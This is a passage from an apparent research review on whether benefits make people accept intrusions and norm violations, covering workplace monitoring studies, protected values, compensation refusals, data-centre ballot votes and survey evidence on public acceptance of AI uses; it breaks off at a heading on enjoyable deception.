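Workplaces are a natural setting for testing whether higher earnings make people accept intrusion, because employers already pay the people they monitor. Monitored workers may also get permission to work from home, a safer workplace or useful feedback, or they may just keep their jobs. These benefits can outweigh the monitoring for some workers, but there is little sign that they make workers like being monitored any more.

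### Forms of monitoring

Employers can monitor workers with cameras, microphones, location trackers, or software that logs keystrokes and website visits. Some also feed the data into software that helps decide who gets which shift, target or warning, which is often called algorithmic management. Equitable Growth (2024), an American research organisation, notes that businesses have long monitored workers by hand, but electronic systems let them monitor more.

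The same monitoring tool can serve the worker or the employer. A location tracker can help rescuers find a worker after an accident, or show a manager how long the worker spent at lunch. On websites where people do small paid jobs for strangers, a record of the hours worked can protect a worker from a client who refuses to pay.

There are few good figures on how many workers are monitored. *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work* (Lewis, 2023) cites a 2019 European survey in which 27% of workplaces used data analytics to monitor employees. Online surveys suggest that 60% to 75% of businesses that allow remote work monitor their staff's use of apps, websites or keyboards. All these figures predate the current generation of AI.

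### What the meta-analyses find

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 233 results from 70 independent samples:

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −.10 (−.16 to −.04) |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | .11 (.05 to .17) |
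| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −.01 (−.06 to .03) |
| Misconduct | 11 | 2,815 | .09 (.02 to .16) |

These correlations are small. If an employer monitors half its workforce, a correlation of −.10 means that the monitored half is about a fifth of a standard deviation less satisfied on average. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and satisfaction has a standard deviation of .14 across settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitored workers are more satisfied than unmonitored ones in about a quarter of settings.

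The result for performance weakens employers' main justification for monitoring, which is that it maintains or improves performance. If monitoring does not make workers more productive, it creates no gain that an employer could share with them. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

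Cause and effect are harder to establish. Most studies in real workplaces only compared people or organisations. An employer may install cameras because staff steal, for example, which would link monitoring to misconduct even if the cameras deterred some theft. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem but can be artificial. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in the laboratory, but a correlation of .16 in the field. Perhaps the strain takes longer to develop than a laboratory experiment lasts, or perhaps stressful workplaces monitor more. Half of the studies also date from 2009 or earlier.

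Siegel and colleagues found no clear evidence that explaining the purpose of monitoring makes workers more accepting of it. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −.17 when people received no explanation and −.09 when they learned that the purpose was to maintain performance. But the results for stress pointed the other way, and all the estimates were too imprecise to show a difference. The researchers could not test whether monitoring is less unpleasant when it is presented as a way to help workers develop, because too few studies presented it that way.

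Feedback seems to make monitoring worse for workers, although it is perhaps the most direct benefit a monitoring system can give them. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −.31 when the system gave feedback and −.10 when it did not. The correlation with stress was .27 with feedback and −.02 without. Workers may not regard some feedback as a benefit, such as when a call-centre worker learns that her last call ran twelve seconds over target.

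### How much extra pay workers want

Lewis estimated the price of close surveillance in a conjoint experiment with 2,614 people, recruited by email through an employment centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Most made nine choices between two imaginary jobs, which differed at random in pay, remote work, surveillance and ways for staff to influence the company. In the jobs with surveillance, the employer used audio, video, GPS and software to follow when, where and how people worked, including their conversations with colleagues. In the others, the employer still checked the quality of their work and their weekly output, so the estimated price is for intrusive surveillance rather than for any monitoring.

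On average, respondents treated this surveillance as equivalent to a 16% pay cut. They valued the option to work remotely at 13% of their wages.

Lewis also estimated how the two combine, which allows a test of the familiar bargain in which staff may work from home if they accept tracking. In a job without a union or special channels for staff feedback, remote work was worth 13.6% of wages and surveillance cost 16.3%. Having both together lowered the job's value by a further 1.9%:

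13.6 − 16.3 − 1.9 = −4.6

The average respondent would therefore rather commute to a job without surveillance than work from home under it, unless the remote job paid nearly 5% more. The extra 1.9% is an interaction effect, meaning that people minded surveillance slightly more when they could work from home. This runs against the idea that benefits make people more forgiving.

Workers varied widely in how much they disliked surveillance. If their preferences follow a bell curve, as Lewis assumed in one analysis, about one in six would not mind it at all, and about one in six would dislike it at least twice as much as the average worker. Managers disliked being under surveillance more than other employees did (equivalent to 19% of wages, compared with 16%).

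*The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* reports experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do small online jobs. To accept monitoring, workers wanted an extra $1.80 an hour on Mechanical Turk (about 37.5% of their average hourly wage) and $1.60 on Prolific (about 28.6%). These percentages are high partly because the pay is low, which works out to roughly $5 an hour. For the median worker in Lewis's sample, who earned $26 an hour, a 16% premium would come to about $4.

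The gig workers also wanted more in return when the monitoring collected more information. Telling them about the monitoring policy increased their acceptance only when the monitoring collected little information. Letting them remove sensitive information did not significantly reduce their privacy concerns about heavy monitoring. An employer who intends to record nearly everything may therefore gain little by being open about it or offering staff some control.

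Women on these websites accepted monitoring more readily than men, partly because they thought it would help ensure they got paid. In Lewis's survey, where monitoring offered no such protection, women disliked it more than men did. The workers and the monitoring also differed in other ways, but this is some evidence that workers accept monitoring more readily when it benefits them.

Still, the evidence on price is thin. Lewis's respondents never had to take the jobs they chose, and hypothetical choices may exaggerate how much people value working conditions. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, ran a choice experiment during the hiring process for a real call centre and found that the average worker would give up 8% of wages to work from home, compared with Lewis's 13%. Lewis's figure for surveillance could be too high in the same way, though the pandemic may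 also have changed how people value remote work. Mas and Pallais also found that workers would give up 20% of wages to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice, so even if Lewis's 16% for surveillance is right, workers would mind surveillance less than that kind of scheduling.

What workers accept in return also depends on the kind of monitoring. In *The relationship between restrictive human resource practices and salary among working professionals*, Baglione, Tucci and colleagues (2021) asked mostly full-time employees to trade salary against invasive practices. Conditions at the office mattered most, salary came second, and monitoring outside the office was a distant last, which is surprising because employers don't pay for that part of people's lives. But such rankings depend on how extreme the practices are and how much the salaries differ.

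### When monitoring protects the worker

Workers should find safety monitoring easier to accept because they are the ones who might get hurt. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to consider an imaginary assembly-line worker whose factory had introduced constant safety monitoring. The monitoring covered faulty machinery, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Respondents read different versions, in which human supervisors, an AI system or both did the monitoring.

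Respondents thought the AI would be as effective as human supervisors but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity. They also expected the worker to be less satisfied with the job, by 0.15 standard deviations with AI alone and 0.12 with AI and human supervisors together. Keeping human supervisors involved, which companies often suggest as a remedy, made almost no difference.

Yet respondents did not think the worker should earn more because of the AI. With AI alone, the wage they considered fair hardly changed, and with the combined system it may have fallen slightly. People may not think wages should make up for lost dignity. Or the other effects may have been too small to show up in a question that offered wages in steps of €500.

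Lewis's respondents, by contrast, wanted a lot of money to accept surveillance. But they were choosing jobs for themselves, and the surveillance was for the employer's benefit. In Nikolova's experiment, people judged someone else's job, and every version of the job included constant monitoring. The experiment therefore shows that people care who or what does the monitoring, even when the benefit is the same, but it doesn't show how much safety would persuade someone to accept being monitored at all.

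### Quitting

The best field evidence comes from *Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025), which varied both pay and monitoring at a Chinese electric car factory. The monitors were people rather than software. Randomly chosen new workers received a one-time bonus of 1,600 yuan, almost half a month's pay. Separately, the researchers gave randomly chosen workstations one extra inspection a week for six weeks, in which an inspector rated everyone there on a form. Stations already received about 11 short visits a week, so the change was fairly modest.

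The new workers under extra inspection did better work but were significantly more likely to quit. Replacing those who quit cost the factory more than it gained from the better work. The bonus reduced quitting.

Cai and colleagues write in a summary of the study that the bonus partly offset the effect of the inspections for workers who received both. But they found no significant interaction between the two, so the money seems to have given people another reason to stay without making them mind the inspections less. With only 316 workers in the monitoring experiment, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate interaction.

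Workers also had to repay the bonus if they left before the end of the year, so some may have stayed to avoid repaying it rather than because they were content.

### Why staying is weak evidence of approval

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week and dislikes her employer's monitoring as much as a 16% pay cut. Her job is worth as much to her as an unmonitored one paying $840. She will leave if she can earn $900 elsewhere without monitoring, but stay if she can earn only $800. She objects to the monitoring equally in both cases, so whether she stays depends on her alternatives.

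The same reasoning limits what we can learn from the car factory. About a quarter of new workers there typically left within ten days, so quitting was evidently a realistic option. In a town with one large employer, the same inspections might cause just as much resentment but hardly any departures. Little direct evidence compares workers who can easily leave with those who cannot. Refusing monitoring clearly has worse consequences at work than in driving, since an employee may lose her job, while a driver loses only an insurance discount.

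Some workers stay because they do not know they are being monitored, and they cannot ask for higher pay to accept monitoring they have not noticed. Only 9% of Lewis's respondents believed that their employer tracked their devices with software, though other surveys usually find digital surveillance at more than 30% of workplaces.

People who stay in monitored jobs may also be the ones who mind monitoring least. In Lewis's survey, respondents whose jobs involved surveillance disliked it less than others did. They may have got used to it, or the people who hated it may have left or never applied. A survey of current staff would make the monitoring look more acceptable than it is to workers in general. It could also count workers as consenting when they are only resigned to being monitored.

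### Covert resistance

Workers who cannot leave and are afraid to complain can still resist monitoring. For example, an employee might buy a device that moves her mouse while she reads a novel, causing the monitoring software to rate her as unusually diligent.

The correlation between monitoring and misconduct suggests that some resistance of this kind occurs. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, workers or their colleagues reported behaviour such as wasting time online or breaking workplace rules. One explanation is that workers take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. This is plausible, but employers also monitor workers because they misbehave, so the correlation doesn't establish that monitoring causes misconduct.

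*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment that reduced the monitoring of employees. Some employees cheated more when checks became rarer, but many did not. Those who did tended to think their employer was unfair or uncaring. Monitoring had apparently restrained them without gaining their support. Good behaviour under surveillance is therefore poor evidence that staff accept being monitored.

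### Recording employees to train AI

In 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began monitoring its staff for a newer purpose, training AI models. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements so that the models could learn how people use computers, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta announced the programme to staff in April and at first did not let them opt out.

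Meta said it needed real examples of how people use computers and that the data was "not used for any other purpose" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Employees feared that the tracking software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that they were helping to train their replacements.

By 3 June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every exemption request. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures, and the employees behind it demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

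Later that month, Meta paused the programme because it had left sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). A Meta engineer had discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Two months later, the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

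All of the reported concessions were ways to be recorded less, not payments for being recorded. The episode therefore shows how some workers react when they get almost nothing in return, but not what payment they would have accepted. Some might have accepted a modest one, since people signed up to sell their phone calls to AI companies through Neon for 30 cents a minute. But Neon's users did not have to worry that the buyer was also their employer and might use the recordings to replace them.

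Meta had been open about the purpose and later offered some control, but the protest continued. This fits the experiments with gig workers, in which neither did much to ease concerns about heavy monitoring. However, the petition alone won only pauses and possible exemptions, and Meta suspended the programme only after the security failure. The signatories were also a small minority of Meta's tens of thousands of employees. The others may have approved, feared for their jobs or thought that signing was pointless. If Meta brings the programme back on a voluntary basis, the number of employees who join, and what Meta has to offer them, will be better evidence of their consent than the fact that most did not sign.

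## Which violations can money not make acceptable?

A participant in the study by Tan and colleagues asked for $10 billion in exchange for a piece of personal information. She may have been joking, or she may have meant that she would not sell it at any price, in which case it makes no sense to ask how much benefit would persuade her. Psychologists have studied such refusals for decades. They have found that offering money can make people less willing to agree, but also that many people who say "never" will make exceptions.

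### Protected values and taboo tradeoffs

A protected value is one that a person says must not be traded for money or other ordinary goods. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) argues that such values come from rules about actions, so people care about taking part in a violation as well as about its results. For example, *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) explains that people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change nothing. These people also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Similarly, many people think a lie is wrong even if it does no harm.

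A protected value is different from a very high price. Let u(b, violation) be how good a person finds a situation that combines a benefit b with a violation. An ordinary value has a price, which is the finite benefit b* that makes up for the violation:

u(b*, violation) = u(0, no violation)

With a protected value, no such benefit exists:

u(b, violation) < u(0, no violation) for every finite b

If no amount of money would make a violation acceptable, the violation has no finite weight and the exchange rate is undefined. This is hard to establish with a survey that stops at $100, because researchers cannot distinguish a woman who would sell her medical records for $1 million from someone who would never sell.

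Refusing every sum of money doesn't prove that a value is protected either, because extra money matters less the more of it someone has, as the study of what people would want in return for giving up elections found. Suppose that, on a scale of how much things matter to a man, no fortune is worth more than 10 points and avoiding a violation is worth 12. No payment will persuade him to accept the violation, but saving his daughter's life might, which it would not if the value were truly protected.

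If violating a protected value counts as an infinite loss L in the privacy calculus, the expected loss p × L is also infinite, however small the probability p is. A person with an absolute objection to deception could then never use a chatbot that might lie to her once in ten million conversations. Hardly anyone behaves like this, and Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea.

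Offering money can itself offend people. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, define a taboo tradeoff as a comparison or transaction that violates deep intuitions about the integrity of certain relationships and the values that come from them. They argue that people run their relationships on four models: sharing within a group, rank, equal exchange and market pricing. People usually object most when someone applies market pricing to a relationship based on sharing. For example, a man who works out what his friendships are worth in dollars shows that he is not much of a friend, even if he never acts on the calculation.

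*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which people responded to the pricing of sacred values with outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own values. An offer of money can therefore offend someone who would have agreed without it. A neighbour who gladly helps someone move house, for example, may be insulted if offered $20.

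### When payment backfires

The best-known example comes from Switzerland, where the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. In one survey of 305 people, 50.8% said yes without compensation and 24.6% said yes with it, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). In another survey, of 206 people, the share fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The amount offered did not affect how many people accepted.

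The usual explanation is crowding out, in which payment weakens a motive people already had. Suppose a villager's sense of civic duty counts 10 points toward accepting the site and the burden of living near it counts 8 points against, so she accepts. If an offer of money worth 6 points replaces her sense of duty, she refuses, because the money doesn't outweigh the burden.

The offer could also make the site seem more dangerous, since people might wonder why the government would pay them to accept a safe one. If the villager kept her sense of duty but now put the burden at 17 points, duty and money together (10 + 6 = 16) would not outweigh it. Or she might see the offer as a bribe and refuse because she does not want to sell her consent.

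The bribe explanation fits most easily with the finding that the amount did not matter, because a payment can seem like a bribe whatever its size. But a larger payment might also suggest more danger, which could cancel out its added appeal.

How a company can win people over depends on which explanation is right. If payment only replaces a sense of duty, a large enough sum will still work, which in the example means anything worth more than 8 points. If people take payment as a sign of danger, the company needs to provide convincing evidence that its product is safe. If they see it as a bribe, offering more is unlikely to help.

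The experiment does not show that hosting the waste site violated a protected value. About half of the first sample accepted the site without payment, so they cannot have thought hosting it was wrong regardless of its benefits. They must have objected to something about the offer of payment.

Payment can fail to reduce opposition without backfiring. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans about a planned waste site at Yucca Mountain. Offering annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition. People's willingness to accept the site depended on how serious they thought the risk was to future generations and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it. Nevadans may have felt less of a duty that money could replace, which would explain why the offer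 did not backfire. Their answers also suggest that money does little to make up for a lack of trust.

### Sacred claims and symbolic concessions

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested material offers on people with much stronger commitments. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some were absolutists who would not give up their claim however great the benefit to their people, including the 46% of settlers who thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel.

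The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up any claim to a right of return, which they hold sacred.

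Settlers and students who were not absolutists felt less anger and less support for violent opposition when the deal included a material benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. They did so even when the benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, so they were not reacting only to the offer of cash.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among Palestinian students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by almost half when Israel also made a symbolic concession, such as recognising the Palestinians' right to a state and apologising for past wrongs. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work, so expectations of better results probably do not explain the drop in anger and disgust.

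This is the clearest evidence that a benefit can make an objection stronger. An average across the whole sample could have hidden this effect, because the offer moved absolutists and other participants in opposite directions. But the deals were hypothetical, and people in a violent conflict have reason to appear unwilling to compromise. Participants may also have cared that both sides gave something up, whereas a company that apologises for misleading its customers need not lose anything comparable. Few people are likely to feel as strongly about an AI company's conduct as these participants did about Jerusalem.

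### Do protected values give way?

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people call a value absolute because they have not thought of exceptions. In one experiment, 63 people said whether acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species could ever be acceptable. The researchers then asked some of them to imagine a benefit great enough to justify certain acts. Among those who did this for half of the list, the share of acts they called unacceptable whatever the benefit fell from 48% to 34% for the acts they had reconsidered and hardly changed for the others (46% and 47%).

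Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". This slightly overstates how weakly people hold them, since about 70% of the protected values in this comparison remained protected. In another of their experiments, asking for exceptions made no significant difference overall. The samples were small and consisted mostly of students.

The kind of benefit matters. In a separate experiment, 50 people considered 15 acts, such as buying clothes from a manufacturer that uses child labour, and marked every reason that would make each one acceptable:

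| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It saves a human life | 30% |
| It prevents a global problem | 23% |
| It prevents more of the same thing | 20% |
| It improves living conditions | 17% |
| It is for a good moral cause | 14% |
| There are economic benefits | 11% |

In 38% of cases, participants could not imagine any situation in which the violation would be acceptable. When people in the first experiment found exceptions to their protected values, most traded like for like, such as some lives for more lives.

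*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people outraged by a taboo tradeoff often accept it once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A tragic tradeoff sets one sacred value against another. "We read patients' messages to cut costs" invites outrage, while "we read patients' messages to prevent suicides" makes the reader choose between privacy and life. This may help explain why people in the conjoint experiments would give up elections for safety but not for wealth. It also suggests that curing cancer, Amodei's example of a benefit that would restore trust, would excuse more than saving people time at work.

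A company could abuse this by describing a commercial decision as a matter of life and death, but the framing may not work on the people who object most. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, changing how researchers presented environmental choices did not sway people with strong protected values, but it easily swayed people with few such values.

People also make exceptions when a violation is unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as making a wild plant extinct. In some cases, participants said that the harm was unacceptable at any probability, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without the harm. When the benefit was certain, they still approved the wheat in 43% of these cases if the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5% if it was one in ten. Where participants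 held neither view, the approval rates were 85.5% and 33.7%.

Many people who say that an AI agent must never act without permission might therefore accept one that breaks that rule extremely rarely. But Baron and Leshner warn that their results do not predict behaviour. People who hold a protected value often violate it, sometimes knowingly, and may feel guilty instead of changing their minds about it.

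### Corrupt politicians who deliver

Voters often re-elect politicians accused of bribery, which almost everyone considers a norm violation. This seems to be a clear case of people forgiving a violation for its benefits. Brazilians have a saying for it, *rouba, mas faz* ("he steals, but he gets things done").

Survey experiments give the saying only limited support. When Matthew Winters and Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro described imaginary mayors to Brazilians in a 2013 study, most respondents rejected a corrupt mayor even if he was competent. Another 2013 study, by Marko Klašnja and Joshua Tucker, found that Swedes punished an imaginary corrupt politician whatever the state of the economy, while Moldovans did so only when the economy was bad. The strong claim about AI depends on an interaction like the one in Moldova, where good times seem to have softened the objection itself. Corruption was much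 more common in Moldova, so people there may have expected less of any politician.

In a Spanish conjoint experiment published by Sofia Breitenstein in 2019, a corruption accusation made respondents much less likely to choose a candidate. A good economic record and membership in the respondent's party partly offset this effect.

A corrupt candidate can win even when the average penalty for corruption is large. Suppose corruption lowers a candidate's support by 30 percentage points, while sharing the voter's party adds 20 and a good economic record adds 15. A corrupt candidate with both advantages, facing an honest opponent with neither, can expect to win 50 + 20 + 15 − 30 = 55% of the choices. Voters still penalize the corruption by the full 30 points, but only the corrupt candidate offers them their party and a good economic record.

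It is also easy to reject a hypothetical corrupt politician. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Trevor Incerti found that learning about corruption reduced support for candidates by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but had roughly no effect in field experiments during real elections. Some voters in the field experiments may not have read or believed the information. The true penalty probably lies in between.

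Even real votes for a corrupt politician are weak evidence of forgiveness. A voter who thinks all the candidates steal has no reason to reject the effective one. Similarly, a customer may stay with an AI company after a scandal because its competitors seem no better.

### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, American voters had an unusual chance to reject the AI industry's data centres without giving up its products. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in 40 of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

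The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected the data centre already approved there, and that the mayor disputed that the vote was a referendum on data centres.

These towns were not a random sample, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives in places where opponents were already organised, as Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. But opposition extended beyond these towns. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

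Developers have tried to win communities over with cash and amenities (Hoplamazian, *Want an Animal Shelter?*, 2026). The village of DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion data centre project even though no developer had offered such wide-ranging community investments and protections (Kertscher, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*, 2026). Pennsylvania residents rejected a data centre that came with $10,000 for each household (Myle, *Pennsylvania Residents Still Standing Their Ground, Saying No to $10,000*). President Trump's "data center dividend" also appears to have backfired (Heatmap, *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them*, 2026).

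Much of the objection behind these refusals was to ordinary harms, although they look like the Swiss and Nevadan refusals. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about energy bills and land use, and Mahoney adds water use and air pollution. In principle, money can make up for a higher bill, and a payment of $10,000 would cover an extra $50 a month for more than 16 years. The Pennsylvanians who refused that payment may have expected other harms, doubted the promises or disliked being paid to agree, but their refusal alone does not show which.

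Some objections concerned norms, especially fairness and consent. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who complains that "the same people who are closing our schools" are giving billions to data centres. Mahoney describes a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists for a say in what gets built in their communities. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, were due to consider a measure that would require their approval for expensive projects on a former General Motors site. Someone could support such a measure and still vote for a data centre if the terms were good.

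Voters may also have heard little about the benefits. In the Wisconsin Public Radio report, a pollster says it is hard to find political leaders in the state explaining the benefits of data centres, while the debate focuses heavily on their costs. Most of AI's usefulness was also not at stake in these votes. A resident who uses a chatbot every day can vote against a local data centre and still have the chatbot, because the company can run it from somewhere else.

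## Does a benefit offset deception or loss of human control in AI?

Voters who reject a data centre are judging its effects on their town, not the conduct of the AI systems it runs. To learn how people judge that conduct, researchers have asked them to rate many uses of AI and have run experiments in which machines mislead people or cheat on their behalf. The ratings suggest that a benefit can outweigh dishonesty when a person uses AI for her own purposes, but perhaps not when an organisation uses it. In the experiments, people enjoyed some kinds of deception and often profited from others, but they trusted the machine less even when they enjoyed the deception.

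### What makes a use of AI acceptable

*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, from a survey of 587 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Half of the uses were personal, such as having AI make an online dating profile more attractive, and half were organisational, such as letting AI make hiring decisions. Each participant saw 12 uses and ticked which of five descriptions applied to each: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. Participants then rated how acceptable each use was, from 0 to 6.

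The researchers predicted each use's average acceptability rating from the share of people who had ticked each description, using a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. A company that knows only how useful and how risky people think its product is could guess their verdict fairly well, but knowing the other three qualities would let it predict a further 21.8 percentage points of the variation.

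The next table shows the weight of each quality in 40 personal and 40 organisational uses. The remaining 20 uses concerned how people treat AI, such as being rude to a voice assistant. Each weight is the predicted difference in the rating between everyone thinking the quality applies and no one thinking so.

| Quality | Personal uses | Organisational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Creates benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
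| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

Dishonesty thus harms an organisation about twice as much as it harms an individual, while a benefit seems to help an organisation less than half as much as it helps an individual.

### How much benefit makes up for dishonesty

These weights give an exchange rate. If half of raters call a personal use dishonest, its predicted rating falls by 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 points. To make up for this, the share of people who see a benefit would have to rise by

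0.58 ÷ 2.72 = 0.21

or about 21 percentage points. For the dating profile, 84% of raters called the practice dishonest and 48% saw a benefit. It would take another 36 points, for a total of 84%, to make it as acceptable as an otherwise identical practice that nobody thought dishonest.

If half of raters call an organisation's use of AI dishonest, the rating falls by 0.5 × 2.27 = 1.14 points. Perceived benefit cannot fully offset that loss, because raising the share of raters who see a benefit from 0% to 100% would add only 1.05 points.

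The figure for organisations is much less certain than the one for individuals. The weight of 1.05 is not significant, so its 95% confidence interval includes zero and must also extend to at least 2.1. If the true weight were 2.1, about 54 more percentage points would be enough. The calculation also goes slightly beyond the data. Among the organisational uses that people found least acceptable, letting AI decide university admissions was most often called dishonest, but by only 42% of people.

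People may give less weight to benefit in organisations because the gain can go to the employer, as with workplace monitoring. Participants ticked whether a use created benefit "to someone", which could mean the organisation itself. For example, 63% saw a benefit in replacing a worker with an AI that does the job more efficiently, but the practice scored only 3.68.

It is also unclear what participants meant by "dishonest". About 38% applied the word to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and 41% to letting it decide asylum cases, although neither description mentions a lie. Some people may have ticked it to express general disapproval, in which case the weight for dishonesty partly measures disapproval itself.

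Eriksson and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring each quality separately among people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaging the two. With these more neutral measures, the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variation, so the true figure probably lies between that and 91.4%. The two groups agreed fairly well on which uses were dishonest (a correlation of .59) but much less on which were beneficial (.31). A company that cites its product's benefits to excuse its conduct is therefore relying on the quality that supporters and critics disagree about most.

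More importantly, the survey covers what people do with AI, not what AI systems do to people. In the dating example, a human deceives other humans. The researchers also removed uses that would be wrong with or without AI, including general deception, so the list leaves out many of the plainest lies. The five qualities don't include intrusion on privacy or unauthorised action, so there is no comparable estimate of how much benefit would offset those.

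The exchange rate also does not show that a benefit makes people mind dishonesty less. The formula adds up the effects of the five qualities, so a benefit can outweigh the effect of dishonesty but cannot reduce it. The formula also describes averages across raters. When the researchers predicted individual ratings, the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .51, leaving about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some raters may hold honesty as a protected value.

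The researchers conclude that uses involving deception will face sustained resistance whatever their benefits. Their figures somewhat support this for organisations, but not for personal uses, where benefit has the largest weight of all. They acknowledge that they have not established how acceptability ratings relate to what people do.

### Why a German survey gives benefits more weight

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result for AI companies. They asked 1,100 Germans about 71 short statements on what AI might do within ten years, such as "improves our health" or "is misused by criminals". Each person rated 15 statements on several scales, including how risky, useful and positive the development would be.

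Across the statements, perceived benefit had a standardized weight of .710 in predicting how positively people felt, and perceived risk had a weight of −.504. An increase of one standard deviation in benefit therefore offset an increase of about 1.4 standard deviations in risk. Together, benefit and risk explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people felt.

The survey had no scale for dishonesty, and none of its statements described AI deceiving anyone. This omission can make benefit look more important than it is. In the American survey, people saw less benefit in uses they thought dishonest (a correlation of −.35) or unnatural (−.62). If a survey does not measure those objections, some of their effect will be attributed to benefit.

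Suppose that, in standard deviations, the true weights are 0.30 for benefit, −0.30 for dishonesty and −0.40 for unnaturalness. If researchers measure only benefit, they will estimate its weight as

0.30 + (−0.30 × −0.35) + (−0.40 × −0.62) = 0.65

which is more than twice the true value.

This cannot be the whole explanation. A formula that left out dishonesty and unnaturalness predicted almost all of German opinion, but it should have done poorly if they had affected opinion separately. People's objections may have lowered their usefulness ratings. Respondents gave the second-lowest usefulness score to AI that "creates valuable works of art that are traded for money", although they were told the art was valuable. They may have marked it as useless because they disliked the idea. American respondents could mark a practice as both dishonest and beneficial to someone, but Germans who disapproved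 could express this only through their ratings of risk, usefulness and overall feeling.

The two surveys do not really conflict. The German one shows that benefit matters more than risk in how people say they feel about AI, but not that it matters more than deception.

Brauner and colleagues tested for an interaction between benefit and risk, which forgiveness would produce, and found no significant one (p = .305). With only 71 statements, they could have missed a modest effect, but researchers also found no such interaction at the car factory or in the newer experiment on elections.

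### Deception that people enjoy

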